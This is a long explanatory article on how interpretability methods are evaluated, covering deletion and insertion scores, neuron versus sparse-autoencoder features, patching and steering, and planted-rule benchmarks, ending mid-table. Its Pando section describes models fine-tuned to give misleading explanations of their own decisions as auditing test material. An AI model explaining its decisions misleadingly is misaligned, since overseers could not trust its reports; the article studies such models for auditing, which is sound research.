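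The first two orders tie on deletion, although one puts the link first and the other puts it last. Of the three orders, x1, x3, x2 scores best on insertion because its first two features, one word and the link, together restore the full score. It scores worst on deletion because the other word is removed last and keeps the score up until then. The Shapley values (2, 2, 2) do not determine an order, so the score will depend on how the evaluator breaks the ties.

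*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a related pattern for images. Sharp maps focused on a small region do better on deletion, which rewards a quick fall in the model's output. Spread-out maps do better on insertion because they add useful secondary detail early. The paper recommends deletion because its altered images stay closer to the original. This argument is reasonable, but the paper's own method also scored best on deletion, while RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, scored best on insertion.

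### What the evaluator has to choose

To compute any of these scores, an evaluator must first choose which output quantity to measure, which baseline to use, which sets of features to change and how to combine the results.

The choice of output quantity matters even when the two candidates rise and fall together. Suppose the spam filter converts its points into a probability with an S-shaped (logistic) function centred on 3 points. Then 6 points correspond to 95%, 4 to 73%, 2 to 27% and 0 to 5%. Deleting in the order x3, x1, x2 gives a mean drop of 45 percentage points, and the order x1, x2, x3 gives 53. The two orders tied in points, but the second scores higher in probabilities because a fall from 6 points to 2 lowers the probability by 68 percentage points, about three times as much as the 22 for a fall from 6 to 4.

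Researchers also disagree about the baseline. Bhatt and colleagues list three proposals: an input for which the model's output is about zero, the average of the training data, and a replacement supplied by a trained generative model. If most messages contain a link and the evaluator uses a typical message as the baseline, "removing" x3 changes nothing, and its comprehensiveness falls from 2 to 0. In a credit decision, the baseline also determines whom the applicant is compared with. Shanklin and colleagues argue that US letters explaining a refusal should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo propose a procedure that allows this, though their worked example uses a considerably stronger profile.

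Petsiuk and colleagues used different baselines for deletion and insertion. For deletion they painted pixels a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from the surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because the classifier can mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. Researchers separately dispute whether removals of this kind test the model or merely confuse it.

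The reversal in infidelity came from changing which sets of features are removed. A photograph has far too many possible sets to try them all, and Yeh and colleagues add that removing scattered pixels destroys little information because the neighbouring pixels still show what was there. They removed square patches instead. This suits objects that occupy a compact region, but it probably suits thin or scattered patterns less well.

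The last choice is how to combine the results. The tie at 10/3 in the deletion test depends on giving each step equal weight. An evaluator who cares mostly about the first removal will favour the order that starts with the link, because removing the link first lowers the score by 2, while removing a word first leaves it unchanged. DeYoung and colleagues measured at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, so three of their five removals fall within the top tenth of the ranking.

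### A score for explanations in words

Influence scores need something to change, and an explanation such as "orange mottled plumage" does not name any pixels. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, get around this by turning the phrase into a direction inside an image classifier. Just before its output, such a classifier summarises the image as a list of numbers, z. Yamauchi and colleagues fit a linear map from z to the internal representation of CLIP, a separate model that places images and texts in a common space. They can then calculate the direction v in which z would have to move for the image to match the phrase better, scaled to length 1. The directional score is

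∇g(z) · v,

where g is the classifier's score for the predicted class. This is the rate at which the class score rises as z starts to move towards the phrase. A negative value means that more of the described property would count against the prediction.

Their method, FaithTrace, takes 130 candidate phrases written by two other models, computes the score for each and returns the phrase that scores highest. They compared it with two earlier methods, which choose phrases by their similarity to the image or to a synthetic picture of the important features. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a standard classifier called ResNet-50, FaithTrace's top phrase had a mean directional score of .060, against .031 and .014 for the earlier methods. The score was negative for 4% of FaithTrace's phrases, compared with 25% and 39% for the earlier methods. FaithTrace also led on the other four classifiers.

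This result was nearly guaranteed because all the methods choose from the same candidates and FaithTrace picks the one with the highest directional score. No rival's top phrase can beat it on that score for any image. The comparison shows how much less influence the earlier methods' top phrases have, but it can't show that influence is the right standard.

In a second test, Yamauchi and colleagues moved z towards and away from each phrase, in steps of 1% to 32% of the length of z, and measured the predicted class's lead over its nearest competitor. On ResNet-50, moving towards FaithTrace's phrases raised this lead about three times as much as moving towards those of the better earlier method, and moving away lowered it about twice as much. This test still uses the direction that FaithTrace selected for its slope, but it is slightly more independent than the first because a slope at one point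 does not have to hold over larger steps.

Other models wrote the candidate phrases to fit the predicted class, yet about 86% of randomly chosen candidates had a negative score on ResNet-50. The classifier may not use most of what people would say about a bird, or the map to CLIP may turn many phrases into directions that don't match their meaning. Yamauchi and colleagues generated images to match the shifted features, and in the examples they show, "vibrant blue plumage" did produce blue feathers.

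In another example, evidence other than the score supports FaithTrace's explanation. A classifier had mistaken a jay for a little blue heron. The earlier methods offered generic phrases such as "bird in motion", while FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the background is a likely source of the mistake.

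## Influence tests on features inside language models

FaithTrace starts from a phrase and looks for the matching direction in a network. Researchers who study language models usually have to start from millions of unlabeled internal numbers instead. They must choose which units to treat as features and work out what each one represents before they can test whether it affects the output.

### How researchers find and label internal features

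A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to that list. Much of what is added comes from neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream.

An obvious way to understand a neuron is to collect the passages that activate it most strongly and name what they have in common. Early attempts went badly because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them along overlapping directions, which causes some interference but does little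 harm if the concepts rarely occur together.

If that is right, researchers have to untangle the directions before they can read them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to do this. It rewrites a model's activations h as a sum,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a constant, each dⱼ is a fixed direction and each fⱼ is a number that the SAE computes from h. There are many more directions than h has entries, but training forces almost all of the fⱼ to be zero on any given token. Each fⱼ is a latent, and researchers hope that it stands for one concept.

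Training an SAE doesn't label its latents, so another language model usually does. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features, lists the label "clamping" for one latent in an SAE trained on layer 32 of the language model Qwen3-32B. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the label. The page's examples come from 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, or about two million tokens.

A common alternative to the influence test is to give a feature's label to a judge, usually another model, and ask it to predict where the feature will activate in new text. This requires no change to the model being studied, and it measures whether the label describes what activates the feature. A label can pass even if nothing later in the network uses the feature.

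### The dispute over whether neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can mostly read neurons directly instead of untangling them first. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped establish the view he now rejects. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

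Cammarata thinks the apparently arbitrary mixing was mostly generalisation. On his new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, an IBTimes UK news report on the dispute, adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The response to flames matters to the argument because nobody would have predicted it from the label "cats and cars".

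Part of Cammarata's case is also about influence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition, with the car feature stored in a combination of neurons from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the pattern was present in the activations, but the network did not use it as a hidden car feature.

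IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. A neuron that Cammarata describes illustrates his objection. It first detected "iy", then "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots because each step makes sense. But a judge who had only the label "iy" would not predict that the neuron fires on "do it yourself".

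Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single thing and on how many of the weaker activations are included, which tend to bring in more related topics. He reports, for example, a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include voyages and steam engines in general. He asks readers to treat the figure as a rough indication.

In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the 90% figure is not directly comparable with the roughly 1.7% of neurons judged interpretable in 2023 by a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison: Cammarata now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the rise from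 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or a more generous standard. The two figures alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless might contribute to something quite different in combination with others. This concern would remain even if everyone agreed on the labels.

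### From predicting when a neuron fires to measuring its effect

In November, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each one. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

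Random text is a fairly easy alternative, since most of it is unrelated to any particular neuron's topic. The accuracy would also mean less for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The judge flags 95 of the 100, but it also flags 495 passages in which the neuron doesn't fire, so only about one flag in six is correct.

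Tigges and colleagues' other test of the descriptions is more demanding and measures influence on the model's output. They switched a neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse. They then had a model simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description alone, and put the simulated values in place of the real ones. This undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have undone. A description that correctly named the neuron's topic but got the strength or timing of its firing wrong would do poorly on this test, at least where the errors affected the output.

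Activation labels can still miss what a neuron contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the output in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would probably call this neuron polysemantic, even though it has the same simple effect on the output in both prompts.

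Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's side, but it is a narrower claim than his, because a neuron could help with chess in one passage and with tax law in another without ever contributing both at once.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Influence tests on internal features all replace an activation and rerun the rest of the model, but they differ in the replacement value.

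The spam filter can show the differences. Its score is s = 4z + 2·x3, where z = max(x1, x2), and the same S-shaped curve as before converts the score to a probability of spam. Message A contains both words and a link, so z is 1, the score is 6 and the probability is 95%. Message B contains only a link, so z is 0, the score is 2 and the probability is 27%.

Activation patching runs the model on message A but replaces z with its value from message B. The score falls from 6 to 2 and the probability from 95% to 27%, even though the text of A, including the link, is unchanged. This drop of 68 percentage points is z's contribution to the difference in output between the two messages.

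Ablation sets the feature to zero or to an average instead of using its value from a particular second message. B's value is zero, so zero-ablation gives the same 68-point effect here. If z averages 0.25 over all messages, mean-ablation gives a score of 3 and a probability of 50%, which reduces the effect to 45 points. For an SAE latent, ablation subtracts fⱼdⱼ from the activations and leaves the rest unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

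Steering adds a chosen amount along a feature's direction. Someone could raise z from 1 to 2, although no message ever produces a 2.

Patching requires a separate run for each feature. An SAE with 65,000 latents would need 65,000 runs for a single prompt, which is why researchers often use an approximation, attribution patching. It takes the slope of the output with respect to each feature and multiplies it by the intended change:

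estimated effect = (new value − old value) × slope.

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features together. In the spam filter, the slope of the score with respect to z is 4, so the estimate for the patch from B is (0 − 1) × 4 = −4 points, which is exactly right. The probability is another matter, because its curve is nearly flat at 95%. There the slope is only 0.18:

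| Change to z in message A | New probability | Actual change (percentage points) | Estimate from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 93.1% | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| −0.5 | 73.1% | −22 | −9 |
| −1 | 26.9% | −68 | −18 |
| +1 | 99.9% | +4.7 | +18 |

The estimate is good for the small step but poor for the full steps. It is almost four times too small when z falls by 1 and almost four times too large when z rises by 1. Yet its sign is correct in every row, so an approximation can get the direction of every effect right while being badly wrong about the size.

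Similar errors occur in real language models. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post reporting tests on one model, found that the slope estimate picked good candidates for intervention but overestimated the change at larger steps. The post attributes the overestimates to interactions later in the network and to normalisation, in which the network rescales its activations.

### Scoring a circuit

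A circuit is a subset of a model's components that someone claims is enough to perform a task. To test the claim, an evaluator keeps the circuit, ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the output is left. The usual way to express the result is as a share of the distance between the full model and a model with everything ablated:

share preserved = (output of circuit − output with everything ablated) / (output of full model − output with everything ablated).

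For message A, the full score is 6 and the score with everything set to zero is 0. A circuit that contains only z preserves 4/6 of the full score, or 67%, and one that contains only the link preserves 33%. In terms of probability, the same circuits preserve 76% and 24%. These shares also depend on the replacement value, which is discussed in a later section.

A share can exceed 100% when a circuit leaves out components that lower the output. Suppose the filter also has a unit that recognises known senders and subtracts 3 points. A message with a suspicious word, a link and a known sender scores 4 + 2 − 3 = 3. A circuit that leaves out the sender unit scores 6, which is 200% of the full output. The VGG16 experts had the same problem, recognising far more chainsaws than the full network did. An evaluator who wants a circuit to reproduce the model should penalise a share of 200% as well as a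 share of 50%, but one who only wants to find the components that raise the output can choose the circuit with the highest share.

The size of the circuit also matters, since keeping the whole model trivially preserves its behavior. Tigges and colleagues fixed the size by keeping only the 7.8% of neurons most strongly active for each token in the blocks they studied and setting the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that a model's neurons are already sparse, the property SAEs were supposed to supply.

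In a pseudonymous LessWrong post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) reversed the test by fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Whether such a model is easy to interpret depends on whether a person cares about the share or has to inspect the neurons one at a time.

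The tests also choose a new set of neurons for every token, so they don't find one small circuit that serves the whole model. Keeping the strongest activations ranks neurons by how active they are, the method that did badly on VGG16, so it doesn't quite test influence-based selection. Its success here suggests that activation and influence are more closely related in these language models than in VGG16, and Tigges and colleagues report that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it.

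SAEs may not give sparser circuits than ordinary neurons, even though they are trained for sparsity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and uses this finding to build a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through neurons.

### Features that track a behaviour and features that change it

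People who use SAEs typically look for latents whose activations rise and fall with the behaviour they care about, then steer or ablate those latents. They rarely intervene on all the latents and keep those with the largest effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether scores based on a latent's activations can predict the effect of intervening on it.

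In one example from Guo and colleagues, the model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A feature-importance method based on observed activations selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first ablation altered the activations four times as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

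They also prove that the problem extends beyond one scoring method. To illustrate the proof, suppose two units take equal values on every recorded prompt. A model that reads only the first unit and a model that reads only the second would produce identical records, so any score computed from those records would be the same for both. Yet ablating the first unit would change the output of only the model that reads it.

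In their experiments, almost all of a typical steering change pointed in directions along which the recorded activations had never varied. This is partly because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time. Eleven points can vary along at most ten independent directions, and a language model's activations have thousands. More prompts would cover more directions, but would not help with units that always move together.

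Guo and colleagues propose to estimate the effect of the intervention itself. Write H for the activations, F(H) for the log-probability of the answer (rescaled within each task) and Δ(H) for the change that the intervention makes. The attribution is

α = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ],

the slope of the output in the direction of the change, averaged over prompts. This is what attribution patching computes. They compared it with the prediction of a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the relation between a latent's activation and the output and reads the slope off the line.

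Guo and colleagues derive an exact formula for the difference between the probe's prediction and the attribution, with a separate term for each of three causes. The first is curvature, since the slope of a line fitted across many prompts may differ from the model's slope at any one of them. The second is that the intervention may be largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive, as can happen when ablating a latent that rarely fires. The third is anything that varies with the latent in the data but does not change during the intervention. For example, if ten units always rise together and each adds 0.4 to the output, a probe fitted to only one of them will assign it a slope of 4, even though changing that unit alone moves the output by 0.4.

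They measured the gap on four combinations of model and SAE from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, using eleven tasks. The probe's predictions were typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the attributions. For single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe did worse than guessing, probably in part because it read only the last token of the prompt. When a latent fires only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts that ablating it will change nothing, so it can't get the direction right.

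In the steering tests, the attributions closely matched the effects of small steps. This mainly confirms that Guo and colleagues computed the slopes correctly, since a slope describes the effect of a very small step and a correct one is nearly certain to match. For steps as large as the highest activation they had observed for a latent, they report that attribution was still more accurate than the probe. But the probe was so inaccurate that attribution could beat it with errors as large as those in the spam filter's table.

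The best evidence for choosing features by influence comes from a comparison by Guo and colleagues on held-out prompts, which weren't used to select the features. Ablating sets of latents selected by attribution had larger average effects than ablating sets selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. This result doesn't follow mathematically from the definition of attribution, because the gradient is a local estimate, whereas ablation removes a latent entirely. The result is a good reason to select latents by attribution when the goal is to intervene on the model. It doesn't show that the selected latents have accurate labels, and a correlational score may still be the better choice if the goal is only to detect a behaviour.

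### Recovered features that do nothing when removed

Researchers have no known correct features against which to check the latents in a real SAE. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a small artificial model in which the correct direction for every feature is known. The model is trained to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. It learned to represent the 22 most important features well and dropped the other 10.

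Bal trained SAEs on the model's activations and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction. Cosine similarity, the standard measure, is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Researchers usually ignore the sign.

By this measure, the SAEs that reconstructed the activations most accurately did worst. An SAE that could use 13 latents at a time had an average reconstruction error of 0.0003 but recovered only 11% of the features. One limited to 4 latents had an error about 34 times as large but recovered all of them.

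He then ablated the latent that matched each feature and also steered with it. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were inert: they never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a well-trained SAE, 2 were inert. Some inert latents matched their feature's direction almost perfectly, with a cosine of up to 0.9998.

Bal found two reasons why a latent can point in exactly the right direction and never fire. The degraded SAE is of a type that keeps only the few largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so a latent could be set to zero because others had larger values. The other reason applies to good SAEs too, and comes from how a network stores two features in one dimension.

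Suppose the network stores feature 1 as the number +1 and feature 2 as −1. If h is the stored number, the network recovers feature 1 as max(0, h) and feature 2 as max(0, −h). This works well as long as the features rarely occur together. Now suppose the SAE has one latent for this dimension, with direction +1, which fires only when h is positive. Its direction is the same as feature 1's and the opposite of feature 2's, so a comparison that ignores sign matches it perfectly to both features.

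When feature 2 is present, h is −1 and the latent is 0, so ablating the latent changes nothing. But steering by −1 along the latent's direction makes h = −2 and doubles the output for feature 2. Bal found five such pairs, in which a latent gave highly specific control over a feature even though ablating that latent had exactly zero effect.

A steering test can easily go wrong because of a sign error. In this example, an evaluator who ignored the sign when matching directions and then added 1 instead of subtracting it would get h = 0, erasing feature 2 while trying to strengthen it. Bal documents a class of sign-handling bugs and designed his auditing software to make them impossible.

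His main figures come from a model so small that its true features are known, and he warns against treating them as estimates for production models. He also ran the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts he wrote himself. Only 7 passed the matching test and 1 of those was inert, which is too few to estimate a rate. More worryingly, a handful of latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. At most one of those concepts can be the right name for such a latent, unless they share something nobody has noticed.

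### What successful steering leaves open

Bal's pairs separate two claims that people often run together. Steering shows that the later parts of a network respond when someone pushes the activations in a given direction. Ablation on an ordinary input shows that the network's output on that input depended on the feature's being there. In the spam filter, adding to z raises the score even of a message with neither suspicious word, to which z had contributed nothing. (A zero effect from ablation isn't conclusive either, since another component may take over the job.)

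This affects how to read comparisons between SAEs and simpler tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the output, then used the neurons' own output vectors for steering. These vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods, without labelled examples or extra training. As detectors of harmful text, the same kind of neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

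The steering result is useful to anyone who wants an easy way to control a model. It is weaker evidence that the neurons are the features the model normally uses, because vectors from quite different procedures steered about equally well, and they can't all be the one correct description of the mechanism. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* draws a similar distinction in its safety experiment, where flipping a single token that set the model's mode controlled whether the model engaged with a request. The post claims causal control over engagement, but not a full explanation of unsafe intent.

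## The case for testing against planted mechanisms

Bal had built the model himself and knew which directions were right, so he could tell that some latents with the right direction did nothing. Some researchers think people should test every explanation method this way before relying on it. If a method can't recover reasons that researchers built into a model, they have little ground for trusting it to find reasons nobody knows.

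### Three early designs

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields, in every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images for both. Nobody knows exactly how important a dog's pixels are to either network, but they should matter far more to the one that names objects. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that draws crisp outlines, gave the objects similar importance in both networks. GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, separated the two networks better than any other heatmap method they tested.

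Yang and Kim removed the objects to confirm that their importance differed between the two networks. The object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, which is chance, while the scene network's rose slightly. This check is an influence test, so the benchmark's ground truth depends on one.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified a dataset so that they would know which feature a classifier relied on. They assigned labels at random to photographs of two bird species, then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image with a positive label. The birds no longer carried any information about the label, so a classifier could beat chance only by using the artefact. More generally, if each of the two labels is kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, a classifier that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy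 of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.8, a classifier that gets 95% on a large test set must be using the artefact.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on random labels, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct attribution for those 70 should put nearly all its weight on the region where the artefact can appear. This holds even for images without the artefact, because a network can use a missing watermark as evidence. SHAP, the best of the five methods, put only 69% of its weight there on average. The region covered 40% of the image, so a random heatmap would have put 40% of its weight there.

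They found a similar weakness in attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions for text. In one set of beer reviews, only the articles carried information. Positive reviews used "the" throughout and negative ones used "a". The model was over 97% accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

The third design makes the correct answer known by construction. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) describes DiFull, a test that arranges several images in a grid and wires the network so that some of them cannot affect a given class score. Any credit that a method gives to a disconnected image is certainly wrong. But the test is rather easy for some methods. The plain gradient can't fail it, because a pixel with no path to the output has a gradient of exactly zero.

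### Planting decision rules in a language model

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted rules in language models and measured whether explanations helped an AI agent predict the models' decisions. The benchmark therefore also tests usefulness, though on planted rather than natural behaviour.

Each model makes one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. The input describes the case in ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields, and the number it uses is called its depth. For example, a rule of depth three about policy violations might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and whether the estimated risk exceeds 70.

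Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, on 100,000 examples of each rule. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further.) They discarded models that did not reach 95% accuracy on new examples. They also trained the models to differ in what they say about their own decisions:

- Some learned only to answer yes or no.
- Some learned to add a faithful explanation, which names the fields and values that the rule used.
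- Some learned to add a misleading explanation, which cites a different rule with no fields in common with the true one.

Twenty models for each combination of depth, explanation and kind of decision make 720 in all.

The agent sees ten cases with the model's decisions and has to predict the model's decisions on another 90. The agent consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 reads the ten cases, together with the output of at most one interpretability tool, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to the remaining cases. Only the tool output changes from one comparison to the next.

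### One rule worked through

The simplest rule in the paper's examples outputs "yes" for every used car and "no" for every new one. One input describes a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259, and the model outputs "yes".

Ten such examples are often enough to identify the rule. Suppose that new and used cars are equally common and that the fields vary independently. A two-valued field such as colour then has a 2 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten decisions, in one direction or the other. A numeric field such as price has about a 20 in 1,024 chance, because a threshold can fall anywhere in the ordering. With four irrelevant two-valued fields and five irrelevant numeric ones, the chance that at least one fits all ten examples is roughly one in ten. An agent without tools should therefore usually succeed, and on one-field rules it predicted 94.4% of decisions correctly.

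A tool can help when two fields fit equally well. Relevance patching is a gradient-based method that changes the backward pass using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. On the BMW, it ranked the right field, condition, first with a score of 7.85, slightly ahead of price at 6.82. Year scored 4.80, horsepower 3.74, and the other six fields lower.

The gap looks more convincing when compared with the scores these fields usually get. Across 80 car models, price averaged 7.3 when it played no part in the rule and 15.7 when it did. Condition averaged 2.5 when it played no part and 9.0 when it did. So 6.82 is an ordinary score for an irrelevant price, while 7.85 is well above the average for an irrelevant condition. Price may score high even when it is irrelevant because the method adds up scores over all the tokens in a field, and a number like $37,259 probably takes several. The agent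 did not have these averages and knew from its prompt only that fields with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule.

The other tools gave it less useful information. When Zhong and colleagues started the model's reply with "yes, because", this model, which had not been trained to give explanations, added nothing. The SAE tool lists the latents with the largest gradient-based effect on the answer and their labels. For this input, the labels included "code structure and related programming concepts" and "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions".

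### What the agents predicted

The table shows the percentage of held-out decisions that each agent predicted correctly, averaged over all four depths. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, and each column covers 240 models.

| What the agent received besides the ten examples | Models with no explanation | Models with faithful explanations | Models with misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
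| Relevance patching | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 |
| SAE features | 74.9 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Nothing | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |
| Nothing (tree vote, no language model) | 77.1 ± 2.2 | 76.3 ± 2.2 | 78.5 ± 2.1 |

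Of the interpretability tools, only the two gradient-based attributions beat the agent without tools in every column. Relevance patching led it by 3.7 to 6.4 points and the plain gradient by 2.6 to 2.9. The gradient's intervals overlap those of the agent without tools, but both agents saw the same examples from the same models, so a model-by-model comparison would probably be more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Zhong and colleagues also retrained the car models with two other text formats. Both methods beat the agent without tools in all nine combinations of format and explanation, though the gradient's lead ranged from 0.5 to 6.3 points.

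Neither SAE features nor circuit tracing, which maps how internal features affect one another and the output, brought a reliable gain. The paper describes both as within about one point of the agent without tools, but circuit tracing scored 1.7 points lower than that agent for models without explanations and 2.3 points lower for models with faithful explanations.

The tree vote, in the last row of the table, complicates the good result for gradients. It is a conventional program that does not use the model's internals. It samples 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and takes a vote among the rest. It beat the plain gradient in two columns and came within 0.2 points of relevance patching in one. It had the advantage of being designed for a rule that was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know. Still, the attributions evidently helped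 GPT-5.1 partly by making it easier to draw conclusions from examples it already had.

Accuracy also understates how much the attributions reveal, because knowing the right fields isn't enough to predict the decisions. A four-field tree has 16 possible paths, so ten examples leave at least six of them unseen. At that depth, every agent in the table had an accuracy between 57% and 61%. Zhong and colleagues therefore also scored the agents on whether their written rules named the right fields, using F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included fields. For models without explanations, relevance patching had an F1 of 78.4%, the gradient 73.6%, the tree vote 68.0% and the agent without tools 61.6%. To determine the right fields, Zhong and colleagues used an influence test, in which they resampled each field and counted it if the decision changed more than 1% of the time. They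 report that this test recovers the fields of the planted tree.

### The elicitation confounder

When a model's explanations were faithful, asking the model was the best method, at 81.8%. If a benchmark contained only such models and let an agent both question the model and use an interpretability tool, the agent would do well and the tool might get the credit. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. They argue that it makes results from earlier auditing benchmarks hard to interpret, because those benchmarks did not limit the number of questions or control how well the models explained themselves.

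They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the labelled examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the other information. If the tool adds no information, I is 0 and the best possible accuracy does not change. If I is 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), the tool can raise that accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

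The theorem applies to a perfect predictor, and GPT-5.1 is not one, since the tree vote often did better with the same examples. An imperfect agent can gain from a tool that adds no information to the examples but makes the pattern in them easier to spot. So the gains in the table don't prove that gradients contain information missing from the examples, although the higher field scores make it likely. The models with no explanations or misleading ones address the more obvious problem that the agent could just ask the model.

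An agent that read misleading explanations scored only 1.9 points below one that read none, presumably because the labelled examples often contradicted the stated rule. Some of the explanations still misled it, as its written rules mentioned fields from the false explanation 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

### What the tools' scores respond to

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into one score per field and asked what made the scores vary. They used the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. A score might vary because the tool always favours certain fields, because of the field's value (BMW or Toyota), or because the field is in the rule. The table shows the share of the variance each explains, with each column adding to the ones before it.

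| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
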